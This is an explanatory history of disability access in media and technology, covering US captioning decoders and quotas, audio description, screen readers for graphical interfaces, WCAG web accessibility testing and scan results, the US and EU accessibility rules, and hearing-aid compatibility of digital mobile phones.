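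Customers bought 5,000 decoders in the first month, and in June Sears was selling 1,800 a week, but sales then slowed. The table compares sales with the original forecast of 100,000 a year, counted from the launch.

| Date | Decoders sold so far | Forecast by then | Captioned hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1980 | 30,000 | about 80,000 | about 22 |
| November 1981 | 40,000 | about 165,000 | |
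| Spring 1984 | over 80,000 | about 400,000 | 70 (1984–85 season) |
| 1985–86 season | | | 94 |
| 1987 | | | nearly 180 |
| 1988 | under 200,000 | about 800,000 | 200 |
| 1989 | | | about 390 |

The 1989 figure covers all stations, so part of the jump from 1988 may come from a wider count.

Networks were reluctant to caption more programmes until more households had decoders, and households were reluctant to spend hundreds of dollars on one until more programmes had captions. In 1988 the Department of Education was spending more than $6 million a year on captions, about 40% of the total cost. The total was therefore about $15 million a year, or at least $75 for every decoder sold, which is more than any advertiser would pay to reach one household.

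But a shortage of programmes cannot explain all of the weak sales. Captioned hours rose about ninefold between 1980 and 1988, yet sales remained weak. In the next chapter, *The Stage Is Set*, Strauss describes other reasons found by a 1989 survey for the Department of Education. Many deaf people did not know where to buy a decoder. People with milder hearing loss often preferred to amplify the sound, and some did not want to be seen as disabled. Installation was also hard. One seventy-year-old paid two repairmen a total of $98, and neither could connect the decoder to the television, video recorder and cable box.

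Price mattered as well. In January 1986 the government subsidised the first 50,000 of a new decoder model, cutting the price to $199.99, and a deaf organisation sold it for $160 that spring. Sales still fell far short of the forecast.

CBS made matters worse by staying out of the line 21 system. It preferred teletext, a British-style service that could send pages of news and sports results as well as captions, and said publicly that line 21 would soon be obsolete, which gave people a reason not to buy a decoder. The network began sending captions in both formats in 1984, after hundreds of deaf people protested at more than 100 of its local stations.

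Deaf campaigners had also tried to win captions in court. In 1977 Sue Gottfried and several organisations asked the FCC not to renew the licences of eight Los Angeles stations that did not caption their programmes. The FCC refused, saying it had no rule requiring captions, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1983. In a second case, a federal judge ruled in 1981 that closed captions were no substitute for open ones because decoders cost too much, but an appeals court reversed the decision. The general ban on discrimination did little for deaf viewers without a law specifically requiring captions.

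### A chip in every set

In 1988 a commission Congress had set up to study deaf education proposed ending the stalemate by building decoders into all new televisions. The National Captioning Institute estimated that captions would pay for themselves once they reached between 500,000 and a million homes. Americans bought about 20 million televisions a year, so built-in decoders would reach that many homes within weeks.

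The FCC's chairman, Dennis Patrick, opposed a mandate. He pointed out that captioning had grown 400% in five years without one and that private organisations paid 60% of the cost. He also thought it wrong to charge every buyer for a feature that few would use. The manufacturers' trade association called the proposal a "regressive excise" tax. It said if Congress insisted, the rule should cover one model in each size above 20 inches, which would have put captions in about 40% of sets, all of them expensive.

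Whether chips in televisions would cost less than separate decoders depended on the price of the chip and the number of households that wanted captions. The captioning institute first estimated $10 to $15 a set. In March 1990 EEG Enterprises, which was developing the chip, estimated about $5, falling to $3 once manufacturers were making between ten and twenty million. At $3 to $5 each, chips for five years' worth of televisions, about 100 million sets, would cost $300 million to $500 million, the same as 1.9 to 3.1 million decoders at $160. Chips were therefore cheaper if more than about three million households wanted captions, or about nine million at the earlier estimate of $15 a chip. For comparison, 22.4 million Americans had a hearing loss.

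The Decoder Circuitry Act became law on 15 October 1990, a week after a *Washington Times* editorial called it a contender for "worst legislation in the history of democracy". It applied to sets made or imported from July 1993 with screens of 13 inches or more, which were about 96% of the market.

The number of homes that could show captions then rose quickly. The FCC's *Closed Captioning and Video Description of Video Programming* (1996), a report to Congress, put it at nearly 20 million by mid-1994 and between 50 and 60 million by 1996. Annual spending on captions had risen only to about $20 million. That was roughly 35 cents for each home that could show them, compared with at least $75 for each decoder sold by 1988. CBS captioned four hours of programmes a day in 1991 and 13.5 hours by the end of 1995. The chip was probably one reason for the increase, though federal grants continued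 and the big networks were already captioning nearly all their prime-time programmes in 1989. The FCC had no data on how many people switched the captions on.

Hearing people wanted captions before the chip arrived. In the late 1980s Asian and Latino Americans, many of them presumably learning English, bought nearly 40% of decoders. A 1987 study found that hearing pupils at a Los Angeles high school improved their reading when they had to follow programmes by the captions. The trade association that had fought the law spent 1993 advertising captions to parents, language learners and sports fans with noisy relatives. Its posters at the launch did not mention deaf people. In Britain, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom estimated in 2006 that 7.5 million people used subtitles, about 6 million of whom had no hearing loss.

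### The caption quotas

Cable television was slow to follow the networks. In 1996 the 20 largest basic cable channels and six premium channels captioned about 24% of their programmes overall, though the premium channels captioned over half of theirs. Cable companies told the FCC that captioning everything on basic cable would cost $500 million to $900 million a year, nearly a third of what those channels spent on programming. WSST, a small broadcast station, estimated that captioning its six hours of local programming a day would cost $7,500, while its daily income was about $2,000.

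In 1994 the industry also argued that a caption mandate would violate free speech by compelling broadcasters to speak. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made the same argument, to the dismay of deaf campaigners. Supporters replied that captions only repeat what a broadcaster has already chosen to say. The ACLU's members accepted this in June 1995 and dropped their opposition. Congress required captions in the Telecommunications Act of February 1996, but left the timetable to the FCC and gave viewers no right to sue.

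Campaigners asked for full captioning within four years, broadcasters for eight, and cable companies for ten. The FCC chose eight. Its final rules set quotas for new English-language programmes on each channel: 450 hours a quarter from 2000, 900 from 2002 and 1,350 from 2004, or about 5, 10 and 15 hours a day. From January 2006 all new programmes had to carry captions unless they were exempt. Only 75% of programmes made before 1998 needed captions, and not until 2008.

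The exemptions dealt with most of the cost objections. They covered programmes shown between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., short advertisements, channels in their first four years and companies with revenue under $3 million a year. No company had to spend more than 2% of its revenue on captions. The exemption for short advertisements is harder to defend, because captioning a 30-second advertisement cost $100 to $200, while a national slot could cost more than a million dollars.

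### Audio description as a test of regulation

The equivalent of captions for blind viewers is a voice that describes the action during pauses in the dialogue, which American television calls video description or audio description. PBS tested it in 1988, but by 1996 only some PBS programmes and a few cable ones had it. The FCC explained that description cost about one and a half times as much as captions, and that each programme needed a second script, which raised copyright questions. It said description also needed a spare audio channel, which many stations used for Spanish and only about half of homes could receive.

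The 1996 Act told the FCC to make rules for captions but only to study video description. The FCC set a quota for described programming anyway in 2000, and film studios and others challenged it. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that Congress had not given the FCC the power to set one (Myers 2004, *Accessible Information Technology*). Congress granted that power in the Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act of 2010, and the quota returned in July 2012.

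| Period | Hours required per network per quarter | Hours a week | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2002 | none | none | some PBS and cable programmes |
| April to November 2002 | 50 | about 4 | four broadcast and five cable networks |
| November 2002 to June 2012 | none | none | voluntary, by a few networks |
| July 2012 to June 2018 | 50 | about 4 | the same number of networks |
| From July 2018 | 87.5 | about 7 | the same number of networks |

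Most of the networks regularly supplied audio description only when a rule required it. This is better evidence for the effect of a rule than anything in the history of captions, where a federal subsidy, a chip and a quota came in quick succession and their effects are hard to separate. The switch to digital broadcasting in 2009 made an extra audio track easier to carry, which may have made the 2012 rule easier to obey, but the equipment alone had not brought description back in the three years before the rule.

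The quota of 87.5 hours a quarter is 4% of the roughly 2,180 hours that a channel broadcasting all day fills. The text of the law in PocketLaw's *Video Programming Accessibility* exempts live and near-live programmes. The rule at first covered only stations in the 25 largest markets, and the FCC plans to extend it to the last of the country's 210 markets in 2035.

### New screens lose the captions

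By the time the quotas took full effect, viewers were moving to equipment that the rules did not clearly cover. In 1995 some manufacturers were selling computer cards that received television but not captions. The FCC ruled that the 1990 Act covered these cards only if the buyer bought a large enough monitor at the same time. In 1999 some digital set-top boxes turned out to be removing the part of the signal that carried line 21. The boxes added the captions back to the picture for live viewing, but recordings had none. In 2000 the FCC adopted rules that let viewers choose the size, font and colour of captions on digital sets.

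In 2006, Strauss noted that no federal law required captions for information on the internet. Netflix began streaming films without captions in January 2007, including many that already had them on disc or television. It added captions to some titles in 2010.

The 2010 Act closed part of this gap. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2010) explained to its clients that any programme shown on television with captions had to keep them when a company later put it online. The first deadline, for prerecorded programmes, came in September 2012. The rule did not cover films and series made only for the internet.

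The National Association of the Deaf sued Netflix over missing captions in Massachusetts in 2011 under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars discrimination by businesses that serve the public. Netflix argued that the Act did not cover a website. The judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2012, and in October Netflix agreed to caption everything it streamed by 30 September 2014. The legal question remained open. In 2015 a federal appeals court in California decided, in a separate case, that the Act did not apply to Netflix because the service had no connection to a physical place.

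The delay for streaming was much shorter than the delay for television.

| | Television | Netflix streaming |
|---|---|---|
| First public sale | 1939 | 2007 |
| First captions | 1972 | 2010 |
| General access | 2006 | 2014 |
| Availability lag | 33 years | 3 years |
| General-access lag | 67 years | 7 years |
| Years to reach half of households | about 15 | about 9 (all streaming services) |
| Relative lag | 2.2 | 0.3 |

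Television's lag falls to 54 years if general access is counted from the chip in 1993 instead of the quota in 2006, and its relative lag rises to 2.7 if the first captions are counted from the closed system of 1980. Streaming does far better on any of these counts. But Netflix had an advantage, because captioners, file formats and a large stock of captioned programmes already existed, so much of the work was copying text from one system to another. Streaming also reduced access for a deaf person who had watched a film with captions on television in 2006 and found it online without them in 2008.

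Blind viewers waited longer than deaf viewers. Netflix began streaming in 2007 but had no audio description until April 2015, when it added it to *Daredevil*, a series about a blind superhero. Blind campaigners had asked for it, and no law required it.

### Subtitles in Britain

British broadcasters started subtitling at almost the same time as American ones and avoided the decoder stalemate. The BBC showed its first subtitled programme in 1979 through Ceefax, its teletext service. Viewers typed one page number to see the subtitles and others to read news, weather and football results. Hearing people bought teletext sets for those other pages, so manufacturers had a reason to build in the decoder without a law requiring it. CBS had predicted something like this for the United States, but its refusal to use line 21 didn't help deaf viewers in the meantime.

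Britain still needed quotas to increase the supply of subtitles. The Broadcasting Act of 1990 set ITV, the main commercial channel, a target of subtitling half its programmes by 1998. The Communications Act of 2003 required most channels to subtitle 60% of their programmes within five years and 80% within ten. The BBC reached 100% in 2008, two years after the American deadline for new programmes. The 2003 Act also required audio description on 10% of programmes, when American networks had no duty to provide any. Online services had no subtitle quota until the Media Act of 2024, which sets the largest streaming services targets of subtitling 80% of their programmes and audio-describing 10% after a four-year transition.

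The British case suggests that a feature disabled people need spreads faster when it shares equipment with something other people will pay for. But widespread decoders alone did not lead to full subtitling in Britain, nor did the American chip lead to it on cable.

### Accuracy and automatic captions

The 1997 rules measured the hours of captioning but not its quality. The FCC had already found captions with missing words, poor timing and text that covered weather warnings, and had noted that faulty equipment could remove captions before they reached viewers. Even skilled live captioners, with accuracy of up to 99%, made about two mistakes a minute. Over half an hour of news at 160 words a minute, 99% accuracy leaves 48 wrong words and 98% leaves 96. The percentage also gives every word equal weight, although losing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence and losing "the" usually does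 no harm.

Many local stations used a cheaper method that turned the newsreader's script into captions. The equipment cost $2,500 to $5,000 and using it cost almost nothing, but anything off the script, such as a live interview or a late storm warning, had no captions. In 1998 the FCC required the largest broadcasters to use live captioners for news but let smaller stations keep using scripts.

The FCC adopted quality standards for captions in 2014, after deaf organisations had campaigned for about two decades. Captions must be accurate, complete, in time with the speech and clear of other text on the screen, but the standards set no numerical threshold for any of these. Ofcom measured live subtitles on British television between 2013 and 2015 and found that they typically ran five to six seconds behind the speech, about twice its recommended limit.

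Automatic captions, which speech-recognition software produces, appeal most to stations like WSST. Live captioning cost $150 to $1,200 an hour in 1996, and software costs far less. Software can also caption unscripted interviews, which the script method cannot, so it gives deaf viewers better captions on some local news than they had before. Where it replaces a skilled captioner, captions may be less accurate, particularly for names and when several people talk at once. In 2019 the National Association of the Deaf and other groups asked the FCC to set measurable standards for live captions and to say how they apply to automatic ones. The FCC's next caption rule, in 2024, instead required manufacturers and pay-television companies to make the settings for caption size, font and colour easy to find by August 2026.

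## Computers and the web, 1981 to 2026

Blind people could use personal computers at first, but later the machines stopped being usable for them. IBM's PC, which went on sale in 1981, mainly displayed text, and several companies sold screen readers for it during the 1980s. Judy Brewer, who ran a Massachusetts project on technology for disabled people, remembered a screen reader paired with DOS, Microsoft's text-based operating system, as a "phenomenally good technology". Then offices switched to Windows, and skilled blind workers began to lose promotions and jobs.

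The fullest account of this setback is *Guidance from the Graphical User Interface (GUI) Experience* (1996), by the National Council on Disability, which advises the federal government. It begins with Henry Archin, a blind man who interviewed well for a telephone customer service job in January 1994. The company used Windows, but no Windows screen reader was reliable enough for the work, and Archin did not get the job.

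### Why graphical windows broke screen readers

A PC in text mode displayed 25 rows of 80 characters and kept a number in memory for each of the 2,000 positions. To show a capital A, a program stored the number 65 in the right position and the hardware drew the letter. A screen reader could fetch the same number and send it to a speech synthesiser. Gregg Vanderheiden, who directed an accessibility research centre at the University of Wisconsin, said that getting at the screen's contents had been "as easy as rolling off a log".

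The memory for a graphical screen held only the colour of each pixel, not numbered characters. A typical display of the early 1990s was 640 pixels wide and 480 high, or 307,200 pixels in all. A capital A and the picture of a printer on a button were both stored as clusters of dark pixels among light ones.

The words did exist briefly, at the moment when a program told the operating system what to draw. Berkeley Systems exploited this in OutSpoken, a screen reader that it developed for the Apple Macintosh in 1989, as Schwerdtfeger explained in *Making the GUI Talk* (1991). The method works like this:

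1. A program tells the operating system to write "Print" at a certain place on the screen.
2. The screen reader intercepts the instruction and records the word and its position in a database of its own, the off-screen model.
3. When a window moves or closes, the screen reader updates the database.
4. When the user moves to that place, the screen reader looks up the word and speaks it.

Apple had begun selling the Macintosh in 1984, so its availability lag for blind people was five years. The method missed any text that a program drew without using the operating system's text commands, and icons had no words attached. If the database fell out of step with the screen, the user heard text that was no longer there. *Providing access to graphical user interfaces—not graphical screens* also argued that the whole approach was mistaken, because it described a visual layout to blind people when they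 needed the buttons and menus behind it.

### The threat to stop buying Windows

Vanderheiden began warning blind organisations about graphical interfaces in 1985. By his account, blind computer users told him to work on better DOS screen readers instead, or to campaign for laws against the new interfaces. The threat seemed distant because few offices bought Macintoshes and early versions of Windows sold poorly. The two big blind organisations also left computers to small committees, and Microsoft gave accessibility to a single manager, Greg Lowney.

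By 1994 about eight screen readers were on sale for Windows 3.1. Brewer said users rated the best two as 80% efficient, which was "not good enough to keep your job". Microsoft was already preparing Windows 95, which would push most remaining offices off DOS.

The law offered little help. The Americans with Disabilities Act required employers to accommodate disabled workers, but the Council doubted that it would stop a large company from changing its software when only one or two people were affected. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress added in 1986, required federal agencies to give disabled workers equivalent access to office equipment, but no one enforced it. Lawrence Scadden, the section's main author, said its drafters had been "naive" and had left out the "teeth". Contractors exaggerated how accessible their products were, and agencies found out only when the software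 reached their employees' desks.

At a meeting in August 1994, Microsoft staff told council members that the company did not see the problem as its responsibility. Brewer and Charles Crawford, the state's commissioner for the blind, then turned to state purchasing. States that took federal grants for assistive technology had to certify that they complied with Section 508, and an order from the governor of Massachusetts repeated its principles. Massachusetts told Microsoft that it would lose a multimillion-dollar contract unless it made significant progress by July 1995. Fifteen similar projects in other states asked about joining, and Missouri refused to buy Windows 95 for several months.

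On 25 January 1995 Microsoft promised to build "hooks" for screen readers into Windows. The Council says it is impossible to know which pressure worked, since newspapers and radio were covering the story at the same time. But a later episode suggests that the risk of losing state contracts did. In November 1995 Massachusetts officials learned that Microsoft had left a key accessibility job vacant for more than ten months, and said they would consider this in future purchases. Within two weeks Microsoft had filled the post and added several more developers.

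On 18 March 1997, Microsoft announced Active Accessibility, a standard way for a program to describe what it has put on the screen (Microsoft, 1997). The program creates an object for each button, menu or text box, with a name ("Print"), a role (button) and a state (such as unavailable). A screen reader can request these details and no longer has to reconstruct them from drawing instructions. According to Microsoft's technical documentation, the software was an add-on for Windows 95 and part of the system from Windows 98.

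That was seven years after Windows 3.0, the first version to sell widely, and 12 years after the original Windows. The repair also depended on other companies, because a screen reader still could not identify a button if the developer had left out its description. Within months, in the autumn of 1997, Microsoft itself released version 4 of its web browser, Internet Explorer, which blind people could not use. They had used version 3.02 "quite nicely", according to the National Federation of the Blind's *Microsoft Promotes Accessibility*.

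### Rules for the web

The web opened to the public in 1991, and blind people could use it almost immediately. Early pages were mostly text, which they could read with a DOS screen reader and a text-only browser such as Lynx. Barriers appeared as the web became more visual. Mosaic, a browser released in 1993, showed pictures on the same page as text, and many page authors did not describe them. Some later pages had menus and forms that worked only with a mouse.

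The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, started its Web Accessibility Initiative in 1997 and appointed Brewer to run it. The W3C published the first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in May 1999, with Vanderheiden as one of the editors. Version 2.0 followed in 2008, version 2.1 in 2018 and version 2.2 in 2023. Each version 2 rule belongs to one of three levels, A, AA or AAA. Most laws require the first two, which together contain 50 rules in version 2.1.

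Purchasers now had a standard to test against, which federal agencies had lacked in the early 1990s. Congress strengthened Section 508 in 1998, and from June 2001 federal agencies had to buy and build accessible technology, including websites, unless doing so would be an undue burden. Disabled employees and members of the public could file complaints and sue. Most of Section 508's first web rules came from WCAG 1.0, which was then two years old. The government did not adopt WCAG 2.0 until January 2018, nine years after W3C published it.

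### What a WCAG test checks

Suppose a website has a search button that shows a magnifying glass. Its code might be:

`<button><img src="search.svg"></button>`

A sighted person recognises the picture. A screen reader announces "button", or perhaps reads out the name of the image file, and the user has to guess what the button does. WCAG's rule 4.1.2 requires every control to have a name and a role that software can read. A testing program applies it in this way:

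1. It loads the page and runs the page's scripts, as a browser would.
2. It lists everything with the role of a button.
3. For each one, it looks for a name in the text inside the button, in the description of an image, or in a label elsewhere in the code.
4. If it finds no name, it records a failure.

Adding `alt="Search"` to the image fixes the problem. The browser then passes "Search, button" to the screen reader through the kind of interface that Microsoft introduced in 1997. But `alt="image27"` would also pass the program's check, because only a person can judge whether a name makes sense.

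Other rules set a number. For ordinary text, the contrast ratio between text and background must be at least 4.5, where

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

and L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white scores 1.05 / 0.05 = 21. Grey text with a brightness of 0.184 on a white background scores 4.49 and fails, while a very slightly darker grey of 0.181 scores 4.55 and passes. Hardly anyone could see the difference. A count of failures therefore mixes near misses with buttons that stop a blind customer from paying.

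### A million home pages

WebAIM, a non-profit at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of the million most popular websites every year since 2019. Its program, WAVE, reports only problems that noticeably affect users and very probably break WCAG. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) compiles the share of pages that failed each year. It was 97.8% in 2019, rose to 98.1% in 2020 and fell in each of the next five years. The table shows the three latest shares alongside counts from WebAIM (2024, 2025, 2026) and the 2026 page size from Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026).

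| Year | Home pages with a detected failure | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 48 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51 | 1,257 | 41 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 39 |

An element is any piece of a page, such as a heading, a link or an image. In the 2026 results, both main measures worsened, returning to about their 2024 levels.

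The true failure rate is higher, because automated tools miss many errors. HTTP Archive (2025), which scans 17 million websites a month, cites a British government comparison in which popular tools each found less than half of the accessibility errors. Home pages are also only one part of a site. Davies (2026), in *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, scanned 59,400 product pages in online shops and found that 96% failed at least one WCAG check and 64% had at least one failure that the program rated critical. The 64% figure is a better guide to whether a disabled customer can buy anything, and it suggests that about a third of the pages had only less serious faults that a scan can detect.

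Most of the errors are simple. Six types account for 96% of them, and these six have been the most common throughout. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that 83.9% of home pages in 2026 had low-contrast text, 53.1% had images without descriptions, 51% had form fields without labels and 46.3% had empty links. Agiledrop adds that 30.6% had empty buttons like the one above. The sixth type is a page that does not declare its language, which a screen reader needs to choose the right pronunciation.

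WebAIM attributes the 2026 reversal to larger and more complicated pages, heavier use of third-party code, and automated or AI-assisted coding. The first explanation fits the numbers best. Pages grew by 14% from 2025 to 2026, and errors per page rose by 10%, so errors per page element fell slightly. (Agiledrop reports 22.5% page growth in a year, but that is the growth since 2024.) Developers were making mistakes at about the same rate but building larger pages, which left disabled users with more errors to get past on each page.

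The scan does not record how developers wrote a page, so it cannot show how much AI contributed. Ott thinks a statistician would probably call the rise in failing pages normal variation. A change of 1.1 points across a million pages is too large to be sampling error, but the list of popular sites changes every year, and one rise after five falls is not yet a trend. Low-contrast text, which mainly affects people with low vision, rose by almost five points, while missing image descriptions became less common.

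WebAIM also points to ARIA, extra code that tells a screen reader what an element is when the ordinary code doesn't. A developer who builds a button out of a plain box can use ARIA to give it the role of a button, but if the box doesn't respond to the keyboard, the user hears a button that does nothing. Use of ARIA rose by 27% in a year. Pages with it had 59 errors on average, against 42 for pages without, though WebAIM does not claim that ARIA caused the difference. Given the overall average of 56, these figures imply that about 82% of pages use ARIA, so the pages without it are a minority and probably much simpler.

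### How far behind disabled internet users are

People can be online and still find most websites hard to use, so surveys of internet use look more encouraging than the scans. The table below compares the 2010 Pew survey with Pew's 2016 survey and one from a 2000 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency for telecommunications policy.

| Source | Disabled people | Other people | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
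|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2000 (internet access) | 21.6% | 42.1% | 21 | 0.97 |
| Pew, 2010 (internet use) | 54% | 81% | 27 | 1.29 |
| Pew, 2016 (ever go online) | 77% | 92% | 15 | 1.23 |

The gap in percentage points widened and then shrank, as it does when one group follows another with a constant delay. In log-odds, use among nondisabled people rose by about 0.17 a year. Dividing the gaps in the last column by 0.17 gives a delay of about 6 years in 2000, 8 in 2010 and 7 in 2016. Disabled Americans were therefore about seven years behind, and the gap narrowed by 2016 mostly because use among nondisabled people was nearing its ceiling.

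This estimate is rough because the surveys used different questions to decide who was disabled, and the earliest measured access while the others measured use. The three figures are also not adjusted for age. If age explains about two-fifths of the gap, as it did for home internet access in 2021, the delay between people of similar ages is closer to four or five years.

The gaps in the European figures published in 2025 look smaller in percentage points than in log-odds. The gap between people with severe disabilities and people without any is 13 points, or 1.45 in log-odds, which is wider than any of the American gaps. For people with moderate disabilities, the gap is 0.90 in log-odds.

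None of these surveys records what happens after someone goes online. A blind person who gives up on a job application because its form has no labels still counts as an internet user. When WebAIM asked screen reader users whether better websites or better assistive technology would do more for accessibility, 84% chose websites, according to Pope Tech's *The Human Side of the Web with Jared Smith* (2026).

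### The Justice Department's deadline

The Americans with Disabilities Act has covered state and local governments since the early 1990s, but it set no technical standard for their websites. The Justice Department began writing one in 2010. Department of Justice (2026) gives the history in the course of postponing the result:

- 2010: The department asked for comments on rules for governments and private businesses together. It suggested compliance dates between six months and two years after a final rule, and received about 400 comments.
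- 2015 and 2016: It split the two subjects, then asked for comments again on governments alone. It now suggested two to three years.
- 2017: It withdrew both efforts to consider whether specific web standards were "necessary and appropriate".
- 2023: It proposed a rule for governments only.
- April 2024: It issued the final rule, which required WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026, and smaller ones until 26 April 2027.
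- 20 April 2026: Four days before the first deadline, it moved the dates to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. The change took effect at once, and the public could comment afterwards.

American businesses still have no equivalent rule. Their obligations depend on courts, which have disagreed about whether the Act covers websites, as in the Netflix cases.

The department said in 2026 that it had overestimated how much staff and technology governments had. Universities, school districts and the Small Business Administration's advocacy office had asked for more time. The advocacy office argued that small governments lacked technical staff. A member of Congress wrote that software, including generative AI, could not reliably convert scientific and mathematical material without human checks. The department also worried about lawsuits. Its rule linked to W3C pages that W3C could change at any time,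 so a government might not know exactly what the law required.

Disability organisations replied that the rule was already a compromise reached after 14 years of consultation, and that a delay would hurt colleges that had done the work. The department called the length of the consultation irrelevant to whether governments could now meet the deadline. That is a fair point, but in 2023 the department itself had argued that over a decade of better tools made its dates reasonable. Its evidence for changing its mind was thin. It cited letters, its own observations and a survey of 60 members of one schools association, but gave no measurement of how many governments were ready.

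In May 2026 the National Federation of the Blind, a membership organisation of blind Americans, sued the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had postponed a similar deadline. The complaint, *NFB v. DOJ* (2026), lists what people now do on government websites and apps, including registering to vote, seeing a doctor by video, claiming unemployment benefits and paying parking tickets. The Justice Department may go beyond delay, since the National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) said in June that the department was looking for ways to lower the cost of compliance. The new dates still stood in late November, when Nordqvist's *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026) reported that the rule was already affecting software suppliers, because it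 covers websites and apps that governments obtain through contractors. The rule could therefore influence private software much as Massachusetts influenced Windows.

### The European Accessibility Act

The European Union required public bodies to make their existing websites accessible by September 2020, nearly seven years before the first American deadline for states and cities. The European Accessibility Act, adopted in 2019, extended the duty to private companies. Since 28 June 2025 it has applied to online shops, consumer banking, e-books, computers, smartphones and ticket machines, among other things. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover are exempt.

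| Who has to comply | From | Years after the web opened in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 2001 | 10 |
| EU public bodies, existing websites | 2020 | 29 |
| EU online shops, banks and other consumer services | 2025 | 34 |
| US states and larger local governments | 2027 | 36 |
| Smaller US local governments | 2028 | 37 |

European public bodies follow the standard EN 301 549, which incorporates WCAG and also covers apps, documents and hardware. Other governments have adopted it too. McSaveney reports that New Zealand's draft standard for its own agencies, due to be finalized in early 2027, uses EN 301 549 and requires every government technology contract to use it as well.

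There is little evidence so far that the European Act has improved websites. It took effect in June 2025, and WebAIM's scan of February 2026 found worse results than its scan of February 2025. Agiledrop, which sells accessibility services, takes this as a sign that companies' preparations have not lasted. But WebAIM scans a million sites worldwide, many of which do no business in the EU, so an improvement among European shops might not show in the average. Davies scanned online shops, which the Act covers directly, in July and August 2026, and 96% failed. That is discouraging a year after the deadline, but those shops were also worldwide, and there is no matching scan from before the Act took effect. A fairer test would follow shops that sell to EU customers and shops that do not, before and after June 2025.

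## Mobile phones and smartphones, 1983 to 2026

Hearing aids and teletypewriters generally worked with the first American mobile phones, because the networks that opened in 1983 sent a voice as a continuous analogue signal, much as wired ones did. In the mid-1990s phone companies began building digital networks, which offered cheaper calls and more features. Digital phones garbled teletypewriter messages and made many hearing aids buzz. People with hearing loss were losing access to mobile phones just as other people were starting to buy them.

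### Why hearing aids buzzed

On GSM, the digital system that Europe adopted, eight callers share a radio channel by taking turns. Each phone transmits for about 0.6 milliseconds, waits while the other seven take their turns, and starts again 4.6 milliseconds after it last started. That makes 217 bursts a second. The radio waves themselves vibrate at least 900 million times a second, far too fast to hear, but 217 a second is close to the A below middle C. The buzz arises in four steps:

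1. The phone sends its bursts an inch or two from the hearing aid.
2. The wiring in the hearing aid picks them up, as an aerial would.
3. The amplifier's semiconductors respond to the strength of the radio signal and not to each wave, so they turn the bursts into an electrical pulse at 217 beats a second. *Mobile phones*, a review of the effects of phones on hearing and balance, describes this as demodulation, the process by which a radio extracts sound from a broadcast.
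4. The hearing aid amplifies the pulse along with the caller's voice.

The noise in hearing aids varied with the phone network. *Electromagnetic Interference in Patients with Implanted Cardioverter-Defibrillators and Implantable Loop Recorders*, a paper on heart implants, gives an early North American digital system's pulse rate as 50 a second and its peak power as 0.6 watts, compared with 2 watts for European phones. CDMA, a rival to GSM, caused fewer problems. The noise also depended on the type of hearing aid and the position of the phone's aerial. Many mobile phones did not work with telecoils.

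### From the 1995 petition to the 2003 rules

Congress exempted mobile phones from the hearing-aid law of 1988 because it did not consider them essential. In 1989 the FCC promised to review the exemption at least every five years. Strauss, then campaigning for access, recalls that an industry veteran warned her in 1992 that digital phones were coming and would be hard to fix once on sale. Campaigners asked the FCC to make companies explain how they would serve disabled customers before it granted them digital licences. The FCC refused, and in 1994 it set up an auction of more than 2,000 licences, which raised billions of dollars.

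In June 1995 campaigners petitioned the FCC to end the exemption. Their allies included investors in a planned CDMA network, who hoped to keep GSM out of the country, and the mobile industry dismissed the petition as an attack by a competitor. Companies suggested that people with hearing aids keep using analogue phones or take their hearing aids out. They also argued that hearing-aid manufacturers should add shielding, as the Australian government had required. But the Australian rule was mainly meant to protect people standing near a phone, and shielding is much harder when the phone is against the ear.

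In October 1995 the FCC's chairman told the industry to make its phones work with hearing aids or face regulation, but promised not to delay the new networks. Talks broke down the next year because consumers wanted a date by which every new phone would be compatible and the companies would not give one. Meanwhile, the share of American mobile customers using digital service rose from 8% at the end of 1996 to more than 40% at the end of 2000 and 88% by mid-2003. The FCC never carried out the review it was due to hold every five years.

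The US Federal Communications Commission's plans for analogue service eventually led it to act on hearing aid compatibility. In August 2002 it decided to let companies shut down their analogue networks from February 2008, but said it would extend the date if digital phones still did not work with hearing aids. It reasoned that people with hearing loss were too small a share of customers for the market to serve them. In July 2003 it set deadlines for compatible phones.

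The rules relied on a rating system that engineers from both industries had spent years developing. Each phone and hearing aid gets a score, and the customer adds the two. A total of 4 means the pair is usable, 5 is good enough for regular use and 6 is excellent, so a phone rated 3 suits an aid rated 2. In tests, though, the same phone and the same model of aid gave different results on different people. The system also depended on customers knowing their aid's rating, and few shop assistants could explain it.

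| Deadline for manufacturers | Phones that had to work with hearing aids |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | two models for each type of network (reduced buzz) |
| September 2006 | two models for each type of network (telecoil) |
| February 2008 | 50% of models (reduced buzz) |
| October 2018 | 66% of models |
| October 2021 | 85% of models |
| 15 December 2026 | all models |

By early 2006 the industry had more than sixty phones that met the standard for reduced buzz, whereas eight years of voluntary effort had produced only isolated examples. Some of the improvement came from better shielding in hearing aids over the decade, but the timing suggests that the deadlines caused most of it.

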